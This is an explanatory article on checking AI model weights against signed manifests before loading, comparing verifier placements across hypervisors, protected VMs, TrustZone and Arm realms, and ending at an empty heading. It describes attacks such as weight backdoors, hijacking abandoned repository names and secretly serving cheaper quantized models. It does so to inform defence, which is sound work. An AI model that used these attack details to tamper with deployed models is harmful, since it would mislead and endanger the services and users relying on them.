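# Checking an AI model's integrity before use from inside isolated execution environments and primary virtual machines

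## What does a model verifier check, and against whom?

An AI model reaches its users as a set of files. The largest files hold the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. If a machine loads different weights, it runs a different model, usually with no outward sign. A model verifier is a small program that runs before the model is loaded. It compares the files on the machine with a record of what the model's maker published, and lets the machine use them only if they match. Phones and PCs have checked their operating systems in much the same way for years. Models are harder to check because the files are far larger and the people who depend on a model are often not the people who run it.

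Suppose a company builds a question-answering service on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Customers see only the service's answers. The model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 GB, spread over a few dozen files. The company downloads the files from a public repository to a disk in a rented server. The hosting firm manages that disk, so the company does not fully control it. When the service starts, the server reads the files into its main memory and then copies them to an accelerator, the graphics card or similar chip that does the arithmetic.

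### From the repository to the accelerator

The repository is the most convenient place to attack, because one altered file there reaches everyone who later downloads it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the likely attackers as a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the download between a mirror site and the user. None of them needs access to the victim's server afterwards, or needs to see users' questions or the model's answers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes a cruder method, in which the attacker downloads the weights, edits them and posts the result under the original name on a website that looks genuine.

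An impostor can sometimes use the genuine site. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed this on Hugging Face, a widely used repository where programs fetch a model by its author's name and its own. When an author deleted an account, anyone could register the old name. If the author had first transferred the model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirected old requests to the new address, so users had no reason to change their code. Once a stranger registered the old name, the redirect broke and the stranger's model took precedence. Saraf and Balassiano found models under abandoned names still listed in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered such names and uploaded models with a hidden program that opened a connection back to them. On both platforms, deploying the model gave them access to the environment that hosted it. Google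 now scans daily for orphaned models. Because loading a model can itself run code, a check has to finish before the model is loaded, not just before it gives its first answer.

An encrypted connection protects model files in transit, but it doesn't help if the mirror already holds the wrong file. Once downloaded, the files may stay on disk for months, where malware can rewrite them. A rogue administrator at the hosting firm can do the same without an exploit. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) therefore treat nearly the whole route as hostile: repositories, distribution channels, storage, the host's operating system, and the link between processor and accelerator.

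The operating system can overwrite a model's weights in the server's main memory. Other tenants on the server can also alter them through an attack known as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from adjacent rows and stored bits flip. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) considers this attack by cloud tenants, as well as attackers who reach models on phones or in cars. Accelerators are also vulnerable. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such attack on the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards, which cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Lin, Qu and colleagues later corrupted graphics memory from an unprivileged program even with error correction switched on (*GPUThor*, 2026).

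The company itself may also substitute a model to save money. When customers pay for a 70-billion-weight model, it can serve a quantized copy, which rounds each weight to one byte, takes half the memory and costs less to run. To test whether a customer could notice, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of original models from that of quantized copies. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. There is some evidence that substitution happens. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 endpoints failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through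 the resellers. The identification test is probabilistic, and resellers who hide their suppliers are hardly typical, so the 11 failures show that the motive is real but don't establish how often ordinary hosting firms substitute models.

### What hashes and signatures establish

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the value has 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, and flipping one of the example model's 1.12 trillion bits gives a very different one. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than possible values. The function is secure because nobody has a practical way to find such files.

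A matching hash therefore establishes integrity, meaning that the file is the one from which somebody computed the expected hash, or *reference value*. The check is only as trustworthy as the way the verifier obtained that value. An attacker who has taken over a publishing account can replace both the weights and the hash published beside them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that comparing hashes would expose a poisoned copy, but not every user knows to do it or does it regularly. With an automatic verifier, users at least don't have to remember to compare hashes.

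Digital signatures let users check a file's origin. The maker holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The maker computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the hash. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this test without the private key. A valid signature therefore establishes authenticity in the narrow sense that whoever holds the key approved exactly this file. Signatures also make the reference values easier to distribute, since a user needs one trustworthy public key per maker instead of one trustworthy hash per file.

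A signature alone does not show that the file is the right one. The maker in the example has probably also signed an 8-billion-weight model, an official quantized version and last year's release, and those signatures are all valid. A provider could serve any of these models and pass a test that checks only who made it, so the reference value must also specify the model and its revision.

*BadEngram* (2026) describes a procedure for checking a model before it is loaded. The maker signs a manifest that lists the hash of every file in one approved revision of the model. The verifier checks the signature, hashes every file again, and refuses the model if a file is missing, extra or different. It must check every file because an attack can change only part of the model. One attack in *BadEngram* altered only the parameters that connect a model's lookup memory to the rest of the network, so a check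 on the memory table alone would have passed. The full procedure accepted the original model, rejected the attacked one, and flagged exactly the six blocks of numbers that the attack had changed. It cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its maker signed it, a stolen signing key, or a change in memory after the check.

A model verifier checks integrity and authenticity rather than confidentiality, which means that nobody unauthorised has read the data. Much writing on protected hardware is mainly about confidentiality, because companies want to keep their weights secret and users want to keep their prompts secret. Anyone may read the example model's weights, but it still matters whether somebody has changed them.

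### Virtual machines, hypervisors and trusted execution environments

An operating system such as Linux or Android runs programs and controls the memory, disks and devices they use. Its core, the kernel, can read and change the memory of every program it runs. A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software. It has its own operating system, which works as if it had the hardware to itself, and one physical machine can host many virtual machines. The hypervisor is the software that runs them, divides processor time and memory among them, and keeps them isolated from one another. On a device with several virtual machines, the *primary virtual machine* runs the main operating system and usually starts and schedules the rest.

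A kernel can interfere with the programs it runs, and a hypervisor can normally interfere with every kernel above it. A compromised main operating system cannot interfere with a verifier in a separate virtual machine, but the hosting firm that runs the hypervisor still can.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) uses hardware to change that order. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism: the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only for computation, which protects code and data even if the operating system is compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that software cannot do this alone, because if one kernel module enforces the isolation, another can switch it off. Their design assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside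 the TEE, which is about the right assumption for moving the 140 GB. It also treats the accelerator as a separate device to which the protection must be deliberately extended.

Cai and colleagues regard TEEs as the most robust defense against a provider that swaps models, but they note that customers must then trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. This is a real drawback, though the manufacturer has less to gain than the provider from running a cheaper model on a particular server.

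A TEE may enclose a single program or a whole virtual machine. On servers, a virtual machine enclosed in a TEE is called a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM). *Isolated execution environment* is a broader term for anything that hardware or a hypervisor keeps separate from the main operating system. It includes Android's *protected virtual machine* (pVM), whose memory the main operating system cannot read or change.

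### Two parties called "verifier"

In *BadEngram*, the verifier is a program on the machine that is about to load the model. Specifications for remote attestation use the word differently. In remote attestation, hardware signs a report on the software in a protected environment so that an outsider can judge it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the roles. An "Attester", typically a device, produces evidence about itself. A "Verifier" appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy. A "Relying Party" uses the result to decide how far to trust the device. This Verifier is usually on another machine and does not need to read the model's weights.

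Both kinds of verifier can appear in one deployment. Suppose a hospital wants proof that the company's server runs the published model before sending any patient records. A component on the server hashes the 140 GB model. The server's processor signs a report on the protected environment where that component runs. A service the hospital trusts then judges the report. From here on, *model verifier* means only the component on the server, and *appraiser* means the party that judges attestation evidence. A *measurement* is a hash of code or data that a machine records for comparison with a reference value.

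### Why the operating system's own check is not enough

The simplest check is a command in the server's main operating system that hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest. It takes few resources and detects an altered upload or a bad mirror, but it fails when the attacker controls the operating system. Such an attacker can skip the check, patch the checking program so that it always reports a match, or replace the maker's public key with their own. The subtlest method leaves the checking program unchanged. Every read from the disk goes through the kernel, so a compromised kernel can give the original files to the checking program and the altered ones to the program that loads the model. The check then passes even though the loaded model has been altered.

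| Attacker | Point of attack | Effect of a check by the main operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen account or re-registered name | Repository | Catches the change if the reference value came by another route |
| Interceptor or bad mirror | Transfer | Catches the change, on the same condition |
| Storage administrator | Disk | Catches changes before the check, misses later ones |
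| Compromised operating system or rogue server administrator | Disk, host memory | Attacker can skip the check or fake its result |
| Another tenant on the same hardware | Host memory, accelerator | Misses bits that flip after the check |
| Provider serving a cheaper model | Any point | Proves nothing to customers, since the provider runs the check |

Moving the model verifier into an isolated execution environment stops the operating system from patching it or changing its keys. The operating system can still load a model without calling the verifier, or give the verifier one copy of the files and use another, so some later step has to depend on the verifier's result. The verifier can load the model itself, inside the same protected memory, which ensures that the bytes it checked are the ones that run. Alternatively, the files can stay encrypted, with the key withheld until the check passes.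 Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a model, or the key to it, only to devices that pass attestation. Withholding the key doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the operator can download the weights again. The remaining option is for the customer, here the hospital, to refuse to send its records until remote attestation confirms that the check took place.

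## Where can the verifier sit, and what does each place protect against?

A model verifier can run in a machine's main operating system, where it is easy to install, or in an environment that the main operating system cannot enter. The model can also run in either place, regardless of where the verifier runs. Most of the designs below come from phones, whose makers already put hypervisors and secure hardware beneath the main operating system, but the reasoning also applies to the rented server with its 140 GB model.

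### The primary virtual machine

The design documents of Hafnium, an open-source hypervisor for Arm processors, distinguish one primary VM from several secondary ones. The primary VM runs Android or a similar system and usually owns most of the memory and devices. Secondary VMs are smaller and provide services to it. No VM, including the primary, can read or change another's memory without consent, so an attacker who takes over Android gets no access to a secondary VM's memory.

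An attacker who has compromised Android can still stop a secondary VM from running. Hafnium has no scheduler, so Android decides when each VM gets processor time. Android also forwards interrupts, the signals sent when a device needs handling, and it can withhold or fake them. The designers accepted this because it kept the hypervisor small. A compromised Android could therefore prevent a model verifier in a secondary VM from producing a result, so anyone relying on the check has to treat a missing result as a failure.

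Hafnium's developers no longer support this use. They keep the code only for testing and as a historical reference, according to Hafnium's *Deprecated Normal-World Hypervisor*. Newer systems still use the same division. Server hypervisors also have a privileged VM that manages the others, called dom0 in Xen and the root partition in Microsoft's Hyper-V.

### How Android and Qualcomm restrict the main operating system

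Arm processors have four privilege levels. From lowest to highest, they run apps, the operating system's kernel, the hypervisor, and the most trusted firmware. *AVF architecture* describes how Android's hypervisor, pKVM, takes control during boot. The bootloader starts the Linux kernel at the hypervisor's level, and the kernel then moves down one level, leaving pKVM in control above it. Before this move, security depends on the bootloader having loaded an intact kernel. Afterwards, pKVM treats the kernel as a possible attacker.

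The processor translates every memory address twice, using one table that the kernel controls and a second that pKVM controls. When Android starts a protected VM, it donates blocks of memory to the VM, and pKVM removes those blocks from Android's second table. A compromised kernel cannot reach them even by changing its own table, and trying to do so causes a fault that may crash the kernel. The ordinary Linux hypervisor, KVM, does not apply the second table to the main system, so the main system can read every guest's memory. Some devices bypass the processor's tables and access memory directly, so pKVM requires a hardware filter called an IOMMU in front of each one.

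This only helps if pKVM is harder to break than the kernel. Android's *Security* puts pKVM's privileged part at roughly 10,000 lines of code, against 20 million for Linux. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,756 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Fewer lines don't guarantee fewer serious bugs, but a difference of this size matters. The protection also assumes a locked bootloader, because an owner who unlocks it can replace pKVM.

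Gunyah, Qualcomm's hypervisor, was a separate program from the start. *Adding Third-Party Hypervisor to Android Virtualization Framework* (Berman and Heragu, 2023) lists among its design differences that it removes privileges from all VMs, "including the primary VM". A separate, isolated VM handles policy, such as creating and starting guests. Qualcomm's *Meet Gunyah* distinguishes protected VMs, whose memory the main system cannot reach, from unprotected ones, whose memory it can read in full. Running a verifier in a VM therefore keeps its memory from the main system only if that VM is protected.

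Gunyah also has two features that would suit a verifier. It can schedule a VM itself, whereas pKVM leaves scheduling to Android, so a malicious Android can starve its guests of CPU time. Gunyah can also start a VM before Android boots, so a verifier could be running before any malware in Android starts.

### Checking in the primary virtual machine

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier is an ordinary program or system service in the main operating system. If the model's files pass, the model runs in the same VM or is sent to another. The verifier can use the disk, the network and all the memory, and it needs no new driver or hypervisor changes. It detects a poisoned upload or a corrupted download as reliably as a verifier placed anywhere else.

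All of this depends on the kernel. Secure boot can ensure that the kernel and the verifier start out unmodified, but an attacker can still exploit a kernel bug later. Wu and colleagues assume a kernel that is benign at boot and compromised afterwards. An attacker who controls the kernel can patch or deceive the verifier. Moving the model to a protected VM after the check does not solve this, because the kernel transfers the files and can swap them on the way. The protected VM would have to check them again, so the first check would only avoid copying files that were already bad, which can be worthwhile for a 140 GB model.

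### Checking inside, running outside

Moving only the verifier into an isolated environment is attractive because checking takes little memory. The verifier can hash a very large file piece by piece, without holding all of it at once. The main operating system passes it the pieces, and the verifier compares the resulting hash with a reference value in its own protected memory and reports whether they match. The operating system then loads the model into ordinary memory and runs it on the accelerator as usual.

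The verifier's answer is now safe from forgery, but a compromised kernel can still ignore it, load other files, or load the real model and rewrite some weights a second later. In the hospital example, the server could send a genuine and accurate signed report that an untouched verifier had checked the right 140 GB, while a different model answered the hospital's questions.

This arrangement works better when the checked data leave the machine through the verifier. *VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) considers a customer who pays a cloud firm to train a model and suspects the firm of skipping some of the work. The firm trains on its own graphics cards, outside any protection. A checker on the same machine, inside an enclave built with Intel's SGX (a TEE for single programs), examines the weights after each pass through the training data for signs of faked updates. This tests whether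 the firm did the training work, not whether a file matches its published original. The checker then sends the final weights to the customer with a signed report, so the firm cannot substitute other weights after the check. A model that stays on the untrusted machine to answer questions lacks this protection. AttestLLM, which looks for a hidden mark in a model, also keeps its checker inside a TEE and the model outside.

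Restoring memory protection before checking the hash can also help. Wu and colleagues keep part of their hypervisor's code in ordinary memory and switch off its protection when nobody is using the secure model, because the protection slows other apps. When the secure model is needed again, a component in secure memory first restores the protection against the operating system and then compares the code with a stored hash. The two steps take about 3 milliseconds. The check would find any change the operating system made while the protection was off, and the operating system cannot change the code once the protection is back on. A model's weights could be treated in the same way, but they would then sit in memory that the operating system cannot write to, so the model would no longer be outside protected memory.

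### Checking and running inside

When the verifier and the model share a protected VM, the main operating system only delivers the files, by putting them in a buffer that both sides can read. The protected VM copies them into private memory, hashes the private copy, and loads that copy if the hash matches. If the verifier hashed the shared buffer and copied it afterwards, the operating system could change the weights in between.

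Microdroid is the small operating system Google provides for protected VMs. According to Android, if someone makes an unsigned change to a disk image that Android shares with Microdroid, reading the image produces an error. The VM's own encrypted storage offers weaker protection. It returns a damaged block as garbage without an explicit error, and an attacker can replace a block with an older version. The verifier therefore still needs to check the hash of a model kept on encrypted storage.

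Microsoft proposed a design of this kind for PCs in a patent application filed in 2018, *Protecting Artificial Intelligence Models Using Virtual Secure Mode* (Shen, Nitta and colleagues, 2020). The host operating system receives an encrypted model and passes it to a "virtual secure mode instance", in effect a second virtual machine that the hypervisor keeps apart from the host. The instance decrypts the model with a secret that the developer has placed there, then runs it. A security chip can hold the secret. The host has access only to the questions and answers.

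The purpose is to stop users from copying the model, and decryption alone is a poor check of authenticity. In one variant, the instance holds a private key, so anyone who obtained the matching public key could encrypt their own model and the instance would decrypt it. A verifier would still have to check the maker's signature after decryption. The application has no measurements, so it shows early interest in the idea but doesn't provide evidence that it works.

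### A verifier below the guest's own operating system

A protected VM usually contains a whole operating system as well as the program that runs the model. That program processes text or images from strangers and may have bugs. An attacker who exploits a bug from outside could then take over the guest's kernel and tamper with a verifier running at the same level, without breaking the VM's isolation.

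To prevent this, designers can put the verifier in a more privileged layer inside the same VM. Android's protected VM firmware, for example, is the first code to run in the VM and starts an image only if it can verify it. The research systems EVOLVE and EXIA also place their verifiers in such a layer. Firmware that finishes before the guest starts can check only what is present when it runs. A layer that stays in place can also deny the guest permission to write to the weights, but it adds code that must be trusted.

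By contrast, *ASGARD*, a 2025 system that runs models inside Android's protected VMs, switches off two of Linux's internal access controls in the guest to save space. Moon, Kim and colleagues reasoned that barriers inside the VM add nothing, because the program that runs the model can read it anyway. That argument is sound for secrecy, since a program that reads the weights can leak them. But a barrier inside the VM would still help protect integrity, because the program only needs to read the weights, not change them.

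### Five attackers

The table compares the arrangements. "Compromised app" means a program that does not control the kernel. "Caught" applies only if the verifier obtained its reference value by a route the attacker does not control.

| Attacker | Verifier in the primary VM | Verifier isolated, model outside | Verifier and model isolated together | Verifier in a deeper layer of the protected VM |
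|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered download | Caught: the hash does not match | Caught: the hash does not match | Caught: the hash does not match | Caught: the hash does not match |
| Altered disk | Caught before the check; missed later if the loader reads the disk again | Caught before the check; missed later, since the loader reads the files separately | Caught: the VM runs the private copy it hashed | Caught, if the layer hashes the private copy that the guest will run |
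| Compromised app | Cannot alter the verifier, but can skip it if the app itself loads the model | Cannot alter the verifier, but can ignore its answer if the app itself loads the model | Can change its own questions and the answers it passes on, but not the weights | Cannot change the weights; even a hijacked program inside the VM cannot alter the verifier |
| Compromised main operating system | Fails: the kernel can patch or deceive the verifier | Verifier stays intact, but the kernel can run another model | Weights stay intact; the kernel can block the VM or alter its inputs and outputs | Weights stay intact; the kernel can block the VM or alter its inputs and outputs |
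| Malicious hypervisor | Fails: it can rewrite the VM's memory | Fails: it can rewrite the model, even if hardware protects the verifier | Fails under pKVM or Gunyah; holds if the processor shuts the hypervisor out | Fails under pKVM or Gunyah; holds if the processor shuts out the hypervisor and protects the layer |

Isolating the verifier adds no protection against bad uploads, so someone worried only about those may as well run the check in the primary VM. The placements differ most in the protection they give when the main operating system is compromised, but even then, isolating the verifier adds surprisingly little unless the model is also inside the isolated environment.

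The protection in the hypervisor row depends on who runs the hypervisor. On a phone, it comes from the phone's maker or its suppliers, whom the owner already has to trust for many other things. On the rented server, the hosting firm runs it, so the hospital needs a confidential virtual machine.

### Fitting a model into a small secure world

Running the model inside is much better, but the main obstacle on phones is the limited memory available under TrustZone, the isolation hardware on most Arm devices. TrustZone splits the processor into a normal world, where Android runs, and a secure world for tasks such as storing keys. The normal world cannot read the secure world's memory, though the secure world can read everything. Phone makers keep the secure world small, typically 10 to 32 MB according to Moon and colleagues. A verifier fits easily in that space, but a model with 8 billion weights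 at one byte each needs about 8 GB.

Enlarging the secure world is slow because TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken stretch. On a development board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use, Wu and colleagues found that allocating 8 GB as one stretch took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Reserving the memory permanently avoids the wait but leaves less for other software. In their test, a database running alongside lost over 40% of its throughput.

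The accelerator on a phone is usually a neural processing unit (NPU), which manufacturers leave in the normal world because the camera and other apps need it there. Without the NPU, the secure world must run the model on the main processor, which is too slow for most users. For an 8-billion-weight model and a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments), Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds of computation before the first word of the answer, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU.

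Moving the NPU's driver into the secure world solves the speed problem but adds trusted code. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, estimate that the full driver for their Rockchip chip, with the parts of Linux it relies on, exceeds 60,000 lines, and a bug in any of them could expose both the model and the verifier. TZ-LLM therefore splits the driver. The ordinary Linux driver still schedules jobs and manages power, while about 1,000 lines of code in the secure world take control of the NPU and launch the secure jobs. TZ-LLM also loads the weights in the order the computation needs them, so it can allocate memory, read and decrypt while computing. Compared with an unprotected system that loads weights the same way, the wait for the first word was 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and test, and later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

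Wu and colleagues protect the memory with a hypervisor's second address table, which works block by block and so does not need one contiguous stretch. Their monitor has about 4,500 lines and obtains 8 GB in 0.57 seconds. Once the weights are loaded, the model generates text about 3% more slowly than an unprotected one. Wang and colleagues had rejected such tables because they slow other apps whenever they are active (by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst in their tests) and do not stop devices from reading memory directly. FlexServe addresses both problems by switching the tables off when the secure model is idle and by controlling the devices' own tables, but this requires a larger monitor that everyone must trust.

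Both systems are designed mainly to prevent theft of the weights. The same barriers also stop a compromised Android system from changing the weights in memory, so a verifier in the secure world could rely on those barriers.

### ASGARD: a protected virtual machine with its own accelerator

Moon and colleagues avoid the secure world's limits by putting the model in a protected VM. They extended pKVM on a commercial Rockchip chip, using its existing NPU and the manufacturer's unmodified NPU software. The protected VM starts only on a genuine, locked device and only if the model's provider has signed the VM's image. On first use, the VM proves its identity to the provider and receives the model over an encrypted connection. Before shutting down, it encrypts the model with its own key and stores it on the ordinary disk.

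The VM requests the NPU from the hypervisor when it needs it. The hypervisor then blocks Android's access to the NPU's controls and sets the hardware filters so that only the processor and the NPU can access the VM's memory. Each time the NPU is reassigned, the hypervisor resets it so that no data remain. Android can always take the NPU back, but the hypervisor wipes the memory first.

The added code is modest. The largest piece is a driver for the hardware filter, about 2,000 lines on top of pKVM's original 12,000. Moving the related power and clock management into the hypervisor would have added another 13,000 lines, so Moon and colleagues left those tasks to Android. This is safe on their chip because switching off a filter also switches off the device behind it, but other chips may not work that way. They also cut the guest system down to 17.4 MB, which still includes a Linux kernel and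 the manufacturer's closed-source NPU software, all running in the same isolated environment as the model.

Protection added 2.01% to the time per answer for MobileNetV1, a small image classifier. Models that use operations the NPU cannot perform slowed down more at first. Each such operation interrupts the main processor, and because Android handles the interrupts, control has to leave the protected VM and come back. This made a small text-generating model run 33.88% slower. Moon and colleagues then grouped the unsupported operations together, which cut the exits from the VM from 38 to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%. Each VM had only 512 MB of memory, so the tests did not cover models with billions of weights.

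Because Android handles interrupts, a compromised Android can also falsely signal that the NPU has finished. The VM may then continue with incomplete intermediate results and produce a wrong answer even though every model weight is correct. This matters more for integrity than for secrecy. Moon and colleagues suggest that the hypervisor could check whether each interrupt is genuine. Their design also trusts the hypervisor and the secure world, since software in the secure world can read and change all of the normal world's memory, including pKVM's.

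### Arm's realms

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes both of those assumptions by adding a new kind of protected VM called a realm. The ordinary hypervisor supplies a realm with memory and processor time, but neither it nor the secure world can read the realm's contents. A small layer of firmware enforces this boundary. The software that everyone still has to trust is this layer and the firmware above it. A realm can be as large as the machine's memory allows.

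Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to run a model this way in *GUARANTEE*. An outside party that everyone trusts supplies the realm's image. The hypervisor loads it and the firmware measures it, after which the hypervisor can add nothing. The realm is then meant to prove its state to the model's provider, who sends the model. No processor with CCA was available, so they used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but does not predict running time. A 16 MB image classifier needed about 1.7 times as many instructions in the realm as in an ordinary VM (1.62 times by the detailed figures). They could not implement attestation because the simulator lacked the component that signs the platform's part of the report.

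A year later, some of the same researchers repeated the test with better tracing tools. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) ran eight models, up to the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama, and found that a realm executed 17% to 22% more instructions than an ordinary VM. The figure for the image classifier from the 2024 test was 21%. The earlier count subtracted the simulator's background activity from a total, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers still had no real hardware and call their figures a first approximation. Realms also could not yet take control of an accelerator, so every model ran on the main processor. On a phone, that limitation would probably slow models far more than the extra instructions would.

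A realm takes far more instructions to start than an ordinary VM, and the number grows with the size of the realm's image. In the 2024 test, it took about 27 times as many with a 98 MB image and about 37 times as many with a 139 MB image. Siby and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the image small. The realm then has to load a large model after it starts, so the firmware's initial measurement doesn't cover the model, and a verifier inside the image has to check it separately.

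## What makes the verifier itself trustworthy?

An attacker who cannot get into a model verifier's protected memory can try to replace the verifier before it starts. A fake verifier that approves every file would then run behind the same barriers as the real one. So the verifier has to be checked before it runs, whatever checks it has to be checked too, and the chain has to end in code that nobody can change. This is usually a small program in read-only memory (ROM) that the chip's manufacturer builds into the hardware.

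### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each stage hashes the next one, compares the result with a signed value, and starts it only if they match. The first stage needs a public key to check signatures, so many manufacturers write the key, or a hash of it, into memory that can be written only once. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes how this works on phones. The phone loads a small partition, such as the one holding the kernel, into memory and hashes all of it before running its contents. The system partition is too large for that, so the phone checks its blocks against a hash tree as it reads them, and rejects the data if the root hash does not match the expected value.

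In measured boot, each stage also hashes the next, but it only records the hash and then starts the next stage regardless. Later software must not be able to erase the record, so hardware often keeps it in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds R and the new measurement is m, the hardware replaces R with

H(R ‖ m),

the hash of the two values joined together. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malware that starts third can add measurements, but it cannot remove the one that the second stage made of it, because it would have to find an input that gives a hash of its choosing.

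A system can have secure boot without measured boot. For ACRN, an open-source hypervisor used in cars, Project ACRN's *Security High-Level Design* requires signature checks from the processor's firmware up to the guest's kernel but lists measured boot as unsupported. Such a machine won't start an unsigned hypervisor, but it gives outsiders no evidence of what it is running. Measured boot alone would provide that evidence but wouldn't stop a malicious verifier from starting. Secure boot also accepts anything signed with the right key, including old releases, whereas a measurement identifies one exact version. Android's protected VMs therefore use both. According to the Android Open Source Project's *pVM DICE Chain*, each stage is meant to check the next one's signature before measuring it.

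### An Android phone from power-on

On Android, the protected VM firmware (pvmfw) checks the guest before it starts. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* describes how pvmfw gets into the VM. When the phone starts, the bootloader checks the signature on the partition that holds pvmfw, then copies pvmfw into a reserved region of memory and appends some data specific to the phone. When the hypervisor, pKVM, takes control, it closes that region to Android and to every VM. pKVM does not need to interpret the region's contents, which helps keep the hypervisor small.

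When an app later asks for a protected VM, Android's virtual machine manager chooses the VM's memory layout and virtual devices, and copies a guest kernel into the VM's memory. pKVM then loads pvmfw into the VM and makes it the starting point, so pvmfw runs before any code that Android supplied. Because Android configured the VM, pvmfw first checks that the memory and devices are as they should be. Then it checks the kernel, whose image ends with a signed block containing the kernel's hash. If the guest also needs a ramdisk, a small file system that the kernel uses while starting, the signed block must contain its hash too. If any check fails, pvmfw stops the VM. Otherwise it jumps to the kernel's first instruction.

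It matters that the hypervisor, not the main operating system, puts pvmfw in place. In ACRN, by contrast, the privileged "Service VM" launches the virtual firmware that checks each guest's kernel. Project ACRN warns that an attacker who compromises the Service VM may endanger all the other VMs, since the attacker could replace the firmware that does the checking. Qualcomm's hypervisor, Gunyah, follows Android's order and loads pvmfw after the bootloader has verified it.

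App developers cannot sign their own guest kernel, because Android accepts only images signed by Google or the device maker. A developer would instead put a model verifier in an ordinary app package, which the guest system Microdroid loads after it has started. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Microdroid*, the guest mounts its system partition with a hash tree. A manager program then reads the public keys that the VM trusts for app packages, and the guest mounts the package with a hash tree too. If the package fails verification, Microdroid does not finish booting. The developer's signature therefore covers the verifier's code, while the system beneath it depends on the signature of Google or the device maker.

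According to the pvmfw documentation, Android cannot prevent the firmware check, but for debugging, developers with root access can replace pvmfw or start a protected VM without it. A replacement needs its own certificates, for which the documentation suggests a test file. An outsider who traces the certificates back to the phone's maker should be able to tell such a VM from a genuine one, but a local app that only sees that a protected VM is running could not. This is another reason to keep measurements as well as signature checks.

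### Secrets that the main system cannot supply

A verifier may need a private key to prove its identity to an outsider, or an encryption key for files it stores. If Android, which starts the VM, also supplied these keys, a compromised Android could use them to impersonate the verifier. Android can safely choose the VM's memory size because pvmfw can check the result, but checking a key cannot make it secret again after Android has had access to it.

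The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) avoids this problem by having each boot stage compute the next stage's secret. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* gives the formulas. The process starts from a unique device secret (UDS), a random value of at least 256 bits that the hardware holds from manufacture. The first stage measures the second and computes

CDI_Attest = KDF(UDS, H(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden)).

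KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and other data into a new secret and cannot feasibly be reversed. "Code" is the hash of the next program. "Configuration" covers settings that affect security, "authority" is a hash of the keys that secure boot trusts, and "mode" records whether the device is running normally or in a state such as debugging. "Hidden" is optional data that affects the secret but appears in no certificate. The hardware then locks the UDS, and the second stage receives only the new 32-byte secret. It uses that secret in place of the UDS to compute the third stage's secret, and so on.

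If an attacker changes one bit of pvmfw, pvmfw and every stage after it get different secrets. The altered program cannot substitute the old measurement, because the previous stage made the measurement. It also cannot compute the genuine program's secret, because that requires the previous stage's secret, which must be erased or locked before the next stage starts.

Certificates let outsiders follow the same chain. Each stage derives a key pair from its secret and signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and measurements. The manufacturer arranges for an outside authority to certify the key derived from the UDS. pvmfw receives its secrets and the certificates so far, then adds a certificate for the guest. The developers' *Android Virtualization Framework* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022) describes a VM's secret as a function of the device secret and the software from the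 bootloader up to the app, rather than a random number or something kept in a key store.

Because this secret changes with every software update, a verifier that used it to encrypt files would lose them at the next release. DICE therefore offers a second secret, for storage, which leaves out the code and configuration:

CDI_Seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority, mode, hidden)).

An updated verifier with the same signing authority gets the same storage secret, even though its code has changed. This is convenient, but it means that only the signature check keeps unapproved code from obtaining the secret. Google therefore advises using storage secrets together with verified boot.

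The chain also depends on the phone's maker, which has to supply the part from ROM to the bootloader. The last certificate in that part must cover both pvmfw and the hypervisor. pvmfw adds to this chain without fully validating it. *Relax the pVM DICE chain verification test* (Wang, 2024) loosened Android's test because Android had downgraded the requirement to "Strongly Recommended", which suggests that some phones don't meet it. A remote appraiser therefore has to check that the chain begins in the phone's ROM. Ordinary VMs on the same phone have neither pvmfw nor a DICE chain (AOSP Books, *Virtualization Framework*).

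### Old versions with valid signatures

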